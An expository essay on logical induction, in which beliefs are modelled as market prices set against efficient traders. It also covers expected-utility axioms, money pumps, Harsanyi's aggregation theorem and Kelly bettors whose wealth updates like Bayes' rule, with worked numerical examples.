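# Markets of traders and subagents as models of agency after logical induction

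## Beliefs as market prices, and what a coherent agent is supposed to be

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in 2016. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where programs called traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. The reasoner passes their test if no efficient trader can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

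Later writers used markets, bets and bargains among an agent's parts ("subagents") to describe whole agents, which have aims and take actions as well as hold beliefs. They had to address an older account from economics and decision theory, in which a coherent agent behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of one fixed quantity, its utility. Both accounts rely on similar arguments about what a clever opponent could take from someone whose beliefs or preferences are inconsistent.

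### Uncertainty that no observation can cure

A person may not know what a computer will output because she did not see the coin toss that determined its input. Or she may know exactly what the program does, such as compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked out the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish empirical uncertainty, which she can reduce by observing the world, from logical uncertainty, which she can reduce just by thinking more.

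Mathematicians face the second kind all the time. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. By September 2026 the bound was down to 186, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). Both results seem to support the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but neither settles it, and it is hard to say how much support each gives.

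Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. A shorter account of the same work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), refers in its title to our failure to meet it.

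The classical defence of the probability axioms has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti based it on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose a man will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookie can sell him both for $1.20 and pay back $1 whatever the weather. A Dutch book is possible exactly when prices break the probability axioms. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that, in de Finetti's version, the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that his customer doesn't. By that standard, anyone who isn't logically omniscient can be exploited.

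Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookie but limit his computing power. A reasoner should eventually be safe from any betting scheme that a reasonably fast program could find.

### Prices, traders and exploitation

On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of some formal language. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n, and it is also the reasoner's probability for φ. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, anyone may buy or sell a share of φ that day for 75 cents, and the share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists.

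A deductive process reveals truths gradually, as a growing series of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database where mathematicians file machine-checked proofs. With that database as the deductive process, the Riemann hypothesis would have traded below a dollar for more than a century and a half. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

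A trader is a program that writes an order each day. The order lists some sentences and gives, for each, a formula for how many shares to buy, where a negative number means selling. The formula may depend on every price up to and including today's. An efficiently computable trader writes its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader can make money without any information about the subject. One trader in the paper buys whichever is cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, so it profits when the market prices them differently, whatever φ means.

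The formulas must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. For example, χ could be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every price from 50 cents up, the market would have no stable price. If the trader's formula is continuous, its order must be zero at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, and the market can settle there.

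A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is consistent with Dₙ if it respects the connectives "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. In a world W, a trader's position after day n has the value W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), which is the cash the trader has received minus the cash it has paid, plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence true in W, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, over all n and all worlds W consistent with Dₙ, is bounded below and unbounded above.

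Because the definition counts possible gains, a trader can exploit a market without ever owning a share that pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ by itself, so that neither share ever pays out. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the bundle is worth at least $10 in every remaining world. A trader that can keep making such trades exploits the market.

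A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

The proof builds the market from the traders that must not be able to exploit it, starting with a list of all efficient traders. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that doesn't output a valid order within its limit trades nothing that day. Because the list is infinite, trader number k joins on day k.

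Some of these traders could lose enough to swamp the gains of the others once the algorithm adds them together. To prevent this, a routine named Budgeter limits a trader's losses to b dollars. Before each trade, it checks every world that hasn't been ruled out. If the trader's losses have already reached b dollars in any of them, Budgeter cancels the trader's orders from then on. Otherwise, it shrinks the day's order only as much as needed to keep the loss within b dollars in all of those worlds, and leaves the order unchanged if it already meets the limit.

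TradingFirm then combines the budgeted traders into a single trader. It includes a copy of trader k for every whole-dollar budget b, weighted by 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink fast enough that all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If some efficient trader exploits the market, its copy with a large enough b does too, and the firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The other copies can reduce the firm's gains by at most $2, so the firm also exploits the market.

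That leaves MarketMaker with a single opponent, the firm. MarketMaker receives the firm's order for the day as a formula in the prices, before it sets them. Any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, with the result capped at $1 and kept from falling below $0. This adjustment is continuous and maps the set of possible price lists into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only at $1 and sells one only at $0, so it cannot profit from these trades in any world.

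The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain over all days is at most $1, so neither it nor any other trader exploits the market.

### A mispriced pattern, worked through

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is provable by running the program. To keep the sums easy, let the proof of φₙ arrive the night after day n, and suppose only two traders take an interest. (The numbers here are invented, but the rules are those of the algorithm.)

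The buyer, fourth on the list, orders one share of φₙ on day n at any price up to 80 cents, and its order tapers to nothing at 90 cents. The seller, second on the list, sells nothing at 30 cents or below, and its order rises evenly to one share at 50 cents and above. The buyer can never lose a whole dollar, so none of its budgets limits its orders, and its copies add up to a weight of 1/16 in the firm. The seller starts with a weight of 1/4.

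MarketMaker sets the price at which the two orders cancel. The buyer's order for a full share, at weight 1/16, cancels an offer to sell a quarter of a share at weight 1/4. The seller offers a quarter of a share when the price is 35 cents, so MarketMaker sets the price there. When the proof arrives overnight, the buyer makes 65 cents, and the seller loses 65 cents per share on a quarter of a share, or about 16 cents.

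This repeats for about a week, until the seller's losses reach $1. Its copy with the $1 limit then stops trading, and that copy carried half of its weight. Each further dollar halves the weight again. Leaving aside the last, shrunken trade before each limit, the prices go like this:

| Seller's losses so far | Seller's weight | Price of φₙ on day n |
|---|---|---|
| under $1 | 1/4 | 35 cents |
| $1 to $2 | 1/8 | 40 cents |
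| $2 to $3 | 1/16 | anywhere from 50 to 80 cents |
| $3 to $4 | 1/32 | 85 cents |
| $4 to $5 | 1/64 | 87.5 cents |

The price rises gradually toward 90 cents, where this buyer stops buying. Other buyers further down the list have cut-offs at 95 cents, 99 cents and so on, and their purchases push the price the rest of the way to a dollar. If the market had stayed at 35 cents forever, the 90-cent buyer would have kept making 65 cents a day with never more than 35 cents at stake, which meets the definition of exploitation.

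The market learns here mostly because the seller goes broke. A trader that wins can make larger bets if its program specifies them, but its weight in the firm does not increase.

### What the criterion buys, and what it costs

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and approximate safety from Dutch books, and found that ten more followed. The proofs use the same strategy, showing that if the market lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit the flaw for unlimited profits.

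The price of every sentence must settle, because if it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep profiting by buying at the bottom of each swing and selling at the top. The settled prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

More surprisingly, if a fast program can write down a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if its proof would take until day n² or far longer. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had checked out. If the pattern of true and false sentences in a series looks random to every efficient method, the price approaches the frequency of true ones. For example, a sentence saying that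 some remote digit of π is a 7 should trade near 10 cents, provided there is no quick way to predict such digits.

Calibration here means that, among decidable sentences the market prices near 80 cents, the share that are true approaches 80% if it converges. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often.

The market also prices sentences about its own prices, and it trusts its later prices. Roughly, its present conditional price for φ, given that its later price for φ is above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents. For a sentence meaning "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", the market learns to set the price so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell on which side it will fall.

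All this holds only in the long run. One could set every price on day 23 arbitrarily and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite sum from one day of bad prices. No program can compute how long to wait before the price of a provable sentence stays near 1. Such a program could also be used to decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do for a theory strong enough to describe computation. Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer the algorithm for practical use.

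The idea of using a market also predates *Logical Induction*, which credits the computer scientists Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. In 2012 they derived probabilities from a market of bettors following the Kelly rule for staking wealth. The new part was extending this to every sentence of a formal language while keeping the paradoxes of self-reference under control.

### The four axioms

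The standard account of what an agent wants, as opposed to what it believes, goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered someone choosing among lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. Textbooks now give their conditions on that person's preferences as four axioms.

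The first is completeness, which requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has job offers from a hospital and an orchestra and cannot rank them. To test whether she is indifferent, the hospital could add a thousand euros to its offer. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the hospital. If she still cannot rank the offers, she violates completeness.

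Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, given those preferences, she finds some gamble between A and C equally as good as B. This rules out an outcome so terrible that she would refuse even the slightest chance of it, whatever the possible gain.

Most of the mathematical argument depends on the last axiom, independence. Suppose you can choose between two tickets, and a coin toss decides what you get. Both tickets give you C on tails, but on heads one gives you A and the other gives you B. If you prefer A to B, you should prefer the ticket with A, because the tickets differ only on heads. The same goes for any other odds and any other C.

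Many people violate the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais offered choices like the following. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $1 million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $5 million. But the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, and under independence, a part shared by both options cannot affect the choice.

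The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility. To construct the utilities, one assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Completeness and continuity guarantee that every other outcome is as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is that gamble's probability of yielding the best outcome. Independence then lets one replace the outcomes in a lottery with their matching gambles, which is why the utilities are averaged. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit.

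### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms, the money pump, resembles the Dutch book. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, I can sell you B for your C and a cent, then A for your B and a cent, then C for your A and a cent. You then hold C again but are three cents poorer, and I can repeat the cycle. Garrabrant and colleagues credit von Neumann and Morgenstern with an argument of this sort, which is a little loose. The 1944 book derives utilities from axioms, and Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes first published the money pump in 1955.

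An agent that violates independence can also be money-pumped. Suppose you prefer A to B, but prefer a ticket that gives you B on heads and C on tails to one that gives you A on heads and C on tails. You hold the A ticket and pay a cent to exchange it for the B ticket. If the coin lands heads, you get B and pay another cent to swap it for A, which leaves you two cents poorer than if you had kept the A ticket. If it lands tails, you get C, as you would have with the A ticket, but you are a cent poorer.

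In each of these stories, the agent loses by its own standards, because it ends up with something it ranks below what it could have kept. The stories work only if the agent takes every trade that looks good at the moment, without anticipating the next one. In the coin-toss case, it must also abandon its plan once the coin has landed. Someone who took the B ticket because she liked the whole gamble, and then stuck with B, would pay only the first cent, and she would get a ticket she liked better.

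The argument looks weakest for completeness. Our job-seeker holds the hospital offer with the extra thousand. She cannot rank it against the orchestra, so she may switch to the orchestra. She cannot rank that against the hospital's original offer either, so she may switch again, which leaves her a thousand euros worse off. But the argument shows only that her preferences permit these switches. She can keep her incomplete preferences and still avoid being pumped if she never accepts something she ranks below an option she has already given up.

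### Harsanyi's theorem

The agent in the axioms need not be one person. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that satisfies the four axioms and whose members each satisfy them too. Each member then has a utility function, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member prefers the reverse, all the weights are positive.

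Because of the link, the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities for it. Each member's expected utility for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of their expected utilities for the two, weighted by the mixing probabilities, and the same is true of the group's. The function from the members' utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant.

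Ann and Ben own a bakery together. For Ann, expanding it has utility 1, selling it 0 and carrying on as they are 0.6. For Ben, selling has utility 1, expanding 0 and carrying on 0.6. If each partner has a weight of 1, carrying on scores 1.2 and beats the other two options, which score 1 each. If Ann's weight is 3 instead, expanding wins with 3, against 2.4 for carrying on. The theorem does not fix the weights, and could hardly do so, since the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary.

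Now suppose carrying on is impossible. With equal weights, expanding and selling tie at 1, and a coin toss between them also scores 1. So a group that obeys the axioms can never strictly prefer the toss to both options, even though two partners might well want to toss a coin because it is fair. In 1967, Peter Diamond raised this objection to applying the independence axiom to a group's preferences.

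Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone, including the group, uses the same probabilities. If Ann thinks an expanded bakery would probably flourish and Ben thinks it would probably fail, expanding is a different lottery for each of them, and the theorem does not apply.

### A market with nothing it wants

Unlike Harsanyi's members, whose utilities can be added, the traders in a logical inductor have no utilities. The buyer in the example above is a program that writes orders and has no desire for money. Its gains and losses are measured from outside, under the definition of exploitation. The firm weights the traders by their place on a list and stops them when they have lost too much, without bargaining among them or trying to satisfy them.

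The market as a whole has beliefs, in the sense that its prices come to behave like probabilities, but it has no preferences. It can put a price on the sentence "the bakery will fail" without judging failure to be bad. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about its own thinking. For example, one cannot tell it to work on the twin prime conjecture and leave the rest for later. They do expect logical inductors to replace the all-knowing reasoners in the models of economists and game theorists. A logical inductor would supply an agent's probabilities, but the agent's utility function, if it is to have one, and a way to choose actions based on prices would have to come from somewhere else.

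## Kelly bettors who together update like one Bayesian

The traders in a logical inductor have no aims. Garrabrant and colleagues present their work as an extension of an older market whose members want to get richer and all use the same rule, Kelly betting, to decide how much to bet. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that money in such a market passes between bettors exactly as probability passes between hypotheses under Bayes' rule, the textbook formula for revising beliefs on new evidence. The market as a whole learns like a single ideal reasoner, even if none of the bettors ever changes her mind.

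### How much to stake

Suppose a share pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The price is 50 cents, and a woman with $100 believes the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Each share is worth 60 cents to her, so she would make the most money on average by spending all $100. But if she does that at every toss, she will lose everything the first time it lands tails. She could stake a dollar each time, but her bets wouldn't grow with her winnings.

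In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs found a rule between these two, which amounts to staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, doubling one's money and halving it are steps of equal size, and zero wealth is at minus infinity. A Kelly bettor therefore never stakes everything on an outcome she is unsure of.

Let p be her probability for heads, pₘ the market price, w her wealth and f the fraction she stakes. Her stake buys fw/pₘ shares, so she ends up with w(1 − f + f/pₘ) on heads and w(1 − f) on tails. Leaving out ln w, which does not depend on f, she has to maximize

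p ln(1 − f + f/pₘ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which means that

p(1 − pₘ) / (pₘ + f(1 − pₘ)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Multiplying out, most of the terms cancel and leave

f = (p − pₘ) / (1 − pₘ).

If p is 60% and the price is 50 cents, f is 0.1/0.5, so she stakes $20. If the price is above her probability, she stakes the fraction (pₘ − p)/pₘ on tails instead.

She can make the same bet more easily by dividing all her money in proportion to her beliefs, without looking at the price. She spends $60 on heads shares and $40 on tails shares. At 50 cents each, she gets 120 heads shares and 80 tails shares, so she ends up with $120 on heads or $80 on tails, just as if she had staked $20 on heads. At any price, she ends up with wp/pₘ on heads and w(1 − p)/(1 − pₘ) on tails, as long as a heads share and a tails share together cost $1.

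### The price, and what happens to the money

Suppose several Kelly bettors trade only with one another. Bettor i has wealth wᵢ and believes the event has probability pᵢ, with wealth scaled so that the total is 1. They take the price as given and do not try to infer from it what the others know.

If the event happens, bettor i ends up with wᵢpᵢ/pₘ. Betting only moves money around, so these amounts must also add up to 1. That is possible at only one price:

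pₘ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The market price is the average of the bettors' beliefs weighted by their wealth, which statisticians call a linear pool. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their derivation as a simplified version of one by Mark Rubinstein from the 1970s. The formula depends on the bettors having logarithmic utility. If they had constant absolute risk aversion instead, the price would come from a weighted geometric average of their beliefs.

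If the event happens, bettor i's wealth changes from wᵢ to wᵢpᵢ/pₘ. This matches Bayes' rule if we treat wᵢ as the prior probability that her forecast is right, pᵢ as the probability of the event given that it is right, and pₘ as the overall probability of the event. Her new wealth then equals the posterior probability that her forecast is right. The same holds if the event doesn't happen, in which case her wealth becomes wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pₘ).

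Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth. Each had a fixed belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1, about how often an event would happen. Its true frequency was 50%, but by luck it happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. Over those rounds, the wealth of a bettor with belief x was multiplied by x ten times and by 1 − x five times, and divided by the same prices as everyone else's, so it should be proportional to x¹⁰(1 − x)⁵.

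This curve is the Beta(11, 6) distribution, which describes what a Bayesian would believe about a coin's bias after seeing ten heads in fifteen tosses, if she had started out thinking every bias equally likely. The simulated bettors' wealth fitted the curve almost perfectly. The richest had beliefs near two thirds and were about 2.3 times as rich as those who put the probability at 50%. Bettors who had started out at 10% had less than a millionth as much as the richest. The distribution of wealth depends on how many outcomes of each kind there were, but not on their order.

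### Nearly as good as the best bettor

If one of the hypotheses is true and the starting probabilities are sensible, Bayes' rule is the right way to learn. In a real market, perhaps nobody's forecast is right, so Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the market predict badly.

It scores forecasts by log loss. Whenever a forecaster gave probability q to what then happened, her loss goes up by ln(1/q). An outcome she gave 70% costs her 0.36, and one she gave 1% costs 4.6. Let L be the total loss of the market price over some number of rounds, and Lᵢ the total loss of bettor i, who may change her forecast from round to round. Then

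L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of the money she started with.

In each round, bettor i's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the market gave to it. The product of these factors over all rounds is e^(L − Lᵢ), so she ends up with wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). This can't exceed the total wealth, which is 1. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

With 100 equally rich bettors, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however long they bet. Learning theorists call this excess "regret" and already knew the theorem in other settings.

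A market of Kelly bettors can do nearly as well as its best bettor and still settle on the wrong probability. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) considers two Kelly bettors, one who always believes an event has a 30% chance and one who always believes 80%, when the event happens 60% of the time. The second has the lower log loss and ends up with practically all the money, so the price approaches 80 cents instead of 60. A Bayesian who considered only those two hypotheses would make the same mistake.

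The bound also depends on the loss being logarithmic. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) describe an event with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%. Measured by squared distance from the truth, the forecaster is slightly better than the market. But if she bets by Kelly's rule, she loses 28% of her money on average, because the rule treats her forecast as correct. This doesn't contradict the bound, because she is worse than the market by log loss. She gave only 4% to the outcome that usually happens, while the market gave it 10%.

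### One person's wealth, divided among possible selves

In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, applied the same mathematics to a single mind. Someone betting on a coin she hasn't seen yet could turn out to be either of two people, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, and both have a stake in what she does now. Garrabrant proposes that each should own a share of her money equal to the probability that she is that person.

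In Garrabrant's example, three people bet on a coin flip against a house that offers even odds on either side. Scott has $100 and thinks heads has a 60% chance. Kay (Kelly in the original) also has $100 but gives heads only 10%. Marge has $200 and no opinion of her own. She thinks Scott and Kay are equally likely to be right, so she gives heads 35%.

The Scott who will see heads owns $60 and bets it on heads, and the Scott who will see tails owns $40 and bets it on tails. These bets mostly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet. Kay puts $10 on heads and $90 on tails, a net bet of $80 on tails. Marge puts $70 on heads and $130 on tails, a net bet of $60 on tails.

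Scott and Kay's bets, taken together, also come to $60 on tails. Then the coin lands heads, and the house offers the same bets on another toss:

| | Money | Chance of heads | Net bet | Money after heads | New chance of heads | Next net bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | 60% | $24 on heads |
| Kay | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | 10% | $16 on tails |
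| Scott and Kay together | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 53% | $8 on heads |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 53% | $8 on heads |

Scott and Kay each had a single hypothesis about the coin, so neither changes their mind. Marge considered both hypotheses. Scott's gave heads six times the probability that Kay's did, so Marge now thinks Scott is six times as likely to be right as Kay. Her new probability of heads is 6/7 of 60% plus 1/7 of 10%, or about 53%. Their bets have also left Scott six times as rich as Kay, so the average of the pair's probabilities, weighted by wealth, still matches Marge's.

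Treating Scott and Kay as one bettor therefore makes no difference. Together, they bet Scott's wealth times his probability plus Kay's wealth times hers on heads. A single bettor with their combined wealth and their wealth-weighted average belief would bet the same amount. The total bet also stays the same if we group bettors into larger bettors or split one bettor into the hypotheses she entertains. Each hypothesis is then a subagent with beliefs and some money but no preferences of its own. Garrabrant calls such parts "epistemic subagents".

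Betting everything on the most likely outcome lacks this property. Under that policy, Marge would put $200 on tails, while Scott would put $100 on heads and Kay $100 on tails, and their two bets would cancel out. Garrabrant compares this policy to majority rule, where the result depends on how districts are drawn, and compares Kelly betting to proportional representation.

Scott's and Kay's bets add up to Marge's only because the house takes no cut. Suppose it pays winners 95 cents for each dollar staked. Scott's best bet falls to $17.90 on heads and Kay's to $79.50 on tails, for a net $61.60 on tails, while Marge bets only $56.30. Scott and Kay are wasting money by paying the house to take opposite sides, and if they first bet with each other for free, the pair matches Marge again. Scott wastes money in the same way if each of his possible selves bets with the house separately. Garrabrant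 has the selves divide what they save by avoiding this through Nash bargaining, a standard rule for sharing the gains from an agreement.

### Betting half as much

Many professional gamblers find Kelly's stakes too large and bet a fixed part of them, often half. They usually defend this as caution. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a more interesting reading. If a bettor stakes λ times the Kelly amount, where λ is between 0 and 1, she bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who believes

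λp + (1 − λ)pₘ,

a weighted average of her own probability and the market price. At a price of 50 cents, Scott would stake $10 if he bet half of Kelly, and also if he bet all of it but believed in 55%. Half of his money follows his own opinion, and the other half agrees with the market and so has nothing to bet on.

Some deference to the price seems wise. In one online prediction contest, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. In theory, if all the bettors are rational and know it, the price already reflects at least as much information as any one of them has, so each should defer completely by setting λ to 0. Nobody would then trade, although people evidently do.

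The equivalence holds for one bet at a time. By Bayes' rule, a bettor who starts out trusting herself and the market equally should trust herself more if she keeps beating the market, but a half-Kelly bettor goes back to an even split before every bet. Garrabrant describes this as the bettor's own opinion subsidizing her deference to the market, and thinks it reasonable for someone who doubts her ability to update correctly. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest adjusting λ based on results instead. If a bettor starts with half her trust in herself and half in the market, the regret bound ensures that she never loses more than half her wealth.

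When everyone bets only a fraction of the Kelly amount, the market no longer follows Bayes' rule. In a simulation with 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of that amount, the price kept fluctuating long after the observed frequency had stabilized. The price behaved as if the weight of each past round fell by 4% with every new round.

This forgetfulness can make the price more accurate. Kets and colleagues also had their two bettors, with beliefs of 30% and 80%, stake only a hundredth of the Kelly amount. Neither went broke, and the long-run price averaged 60 cents, matching the true probability of 60%. With full Kelly betting, the better forecaster ends up with all the money, so the other bettor's belief no longer affects the price and can't offset her error.

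### Is Kelly betting just a taste for logarithms?

The usual argument for Kelly betting is about the long run. Each bet multiplies a bettor's wealth by some factor, so the logarithm of her wealth is a sum with one term per bet. By the law of large numbers, that sum grows at a rate equal to the expected logarithm of the factor, and Kelly's rule maximizes this rate. As the economist Harry Markowitz put it, if one investor's rate is higher than another's, then with probability 1 the first eventually becomes richer and stays richer forever.

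If the woman who believes heads has a 60% chance stakes 20% of her money on each toss, her money typically grows by about 2% per toss. If she staked 50% each time, she would typically lose more than 3% per toss, even though every bet is in her favour.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this argument for decades. Suppose she cares only about the average amount of money she will have. After ten tosses, staking everything each time gives her $619 on average, and Kelly's rule only $148. The $619 consists of a 0.6% chance of $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of nothing, but that shouldn't bother her if she cares only about the average. Betting many times doesn't change this, because when the bets are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the policy that is best for one bet is also best for a thousand.

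Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends using the Kelly rule in practice but grants that it maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. A Kelly bettor can also lose most of their money even after many favorable bets. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each of which returned $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. In a thousand trials starting from $1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269, 166 finished with more than $100,000, and the worst result was $18. Half-Kelly bettors had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145, and only one finished with more than $100,000.

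Writers on the theory of agents continued the dispute. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, whose title originally lacked the "just", argues that the rule is about repeated bets, and that the logarithm follows from goals about growth without any assumption about utility. Abram Demski replied that every argument for the rule either tacitly assumes logarithmic utility or relies on a principle nobody should accept in general. For instance, one argument is that Kelly betting maximizes median wealth in the long run, but someone who cared only about the median would ignore how bad things get in the worst 49% of cases.

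*A non logarithmic argument for Kelly* responds to Demski's challenge by arguing from averages over time. The argument takes two limits, and its author concedes that taking them in the opposite order favours betting everything. The whole disagreement seems to me to come down to which limit is taken first.

If a fixed number of people bet for more and more rounds, those who follow Kelly's rule end up richer. When the number of rounds is fixed and the number of people grows, however, those who stake everything have the highest average wealth.

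Samuelson's objection stands, at least as a point about utility. Garrabrant's argument differs because it applies even to a single bet. It assumes that the Scott who will see tails owns $40. Someone who wants the highest average would take that $40 and bet it on heads, since the Scott who will see heads is 1.5 times as likely to exist. So Garrabrant replaces an assumption about risk with one about fairness between possible selves, which a critic can also reject. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) rebuilds the derivation from smaller pieces and finds many questions still open.

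On either reading, a Kelly bettor behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. The exception is that she would not risk ruin at any odds, which violates the continuity axiom. Apart from this, a group of Kelly bettors is as coherent as its members. It bets like one Kelly bettor with their combined wealth and average belief, which economists would call a representative agent. But the members disagree only about facts, since they all want money and value it in the same way.

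### Next to logical induction

The theorem about Kelly bettors is four years older than *Logical Induction*, and its price formula is decades older. Garrabrant and colleagues still had to change the market considerably before it could handle mathematics.

The older market has a fixed, finite list of bettors. An infinite list would also work if their starting shares added up to 1, because the bound for each bettor depends only on her own share. A Kelly bettor doesn't need a budget because she never stakes all she has, but the logical inductor's algorithm has to impose budgets because it must withstand every efficient program, however much it bets.

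Kelly bettors must also have a probability for every event on offer, and they bet whenever the price differs from it. Similarly, a hypothesis must assign the evidence some probability before Bayes' rule can raise or lower the hypothesis's own probability. A trader in a logical inductor can trade on a single fact, such as that φ and "not not φ" should have the same price, without having a probability for either. The market price therefore can't be a simple average of the traders' beliefs.

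When a Kelly bettor wins, its influence on the next price automatically grows, whereas a winning trader's weight in the logical inductor stays the same.

In the 2012 model, every bet pays out before the next one begins, but a mathematical conjecture can stay open for centuries. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy 2026) partly addresses this by letting Kelly bettors trade while earlier bets are still open. Bob and Alice have $50 each and bet on a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance of winning and Alice gives it 50%, so they trade shares in a home win at 65 cents. After the first quarter, Bob also lowers his estimate to 50%. At the new price of 50 cents, his cash and shares are worth $45, and Alice's are worth $55. Bob has lost credibility before anyone knows who won, and Beuoy shows that these valuations also follow Bayes' rule.

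Beuoy values open bets at the current market price, which would be circular in a test of whether the market's prices are good. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in each world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. This method also works for sentences that no proof will ever settle.

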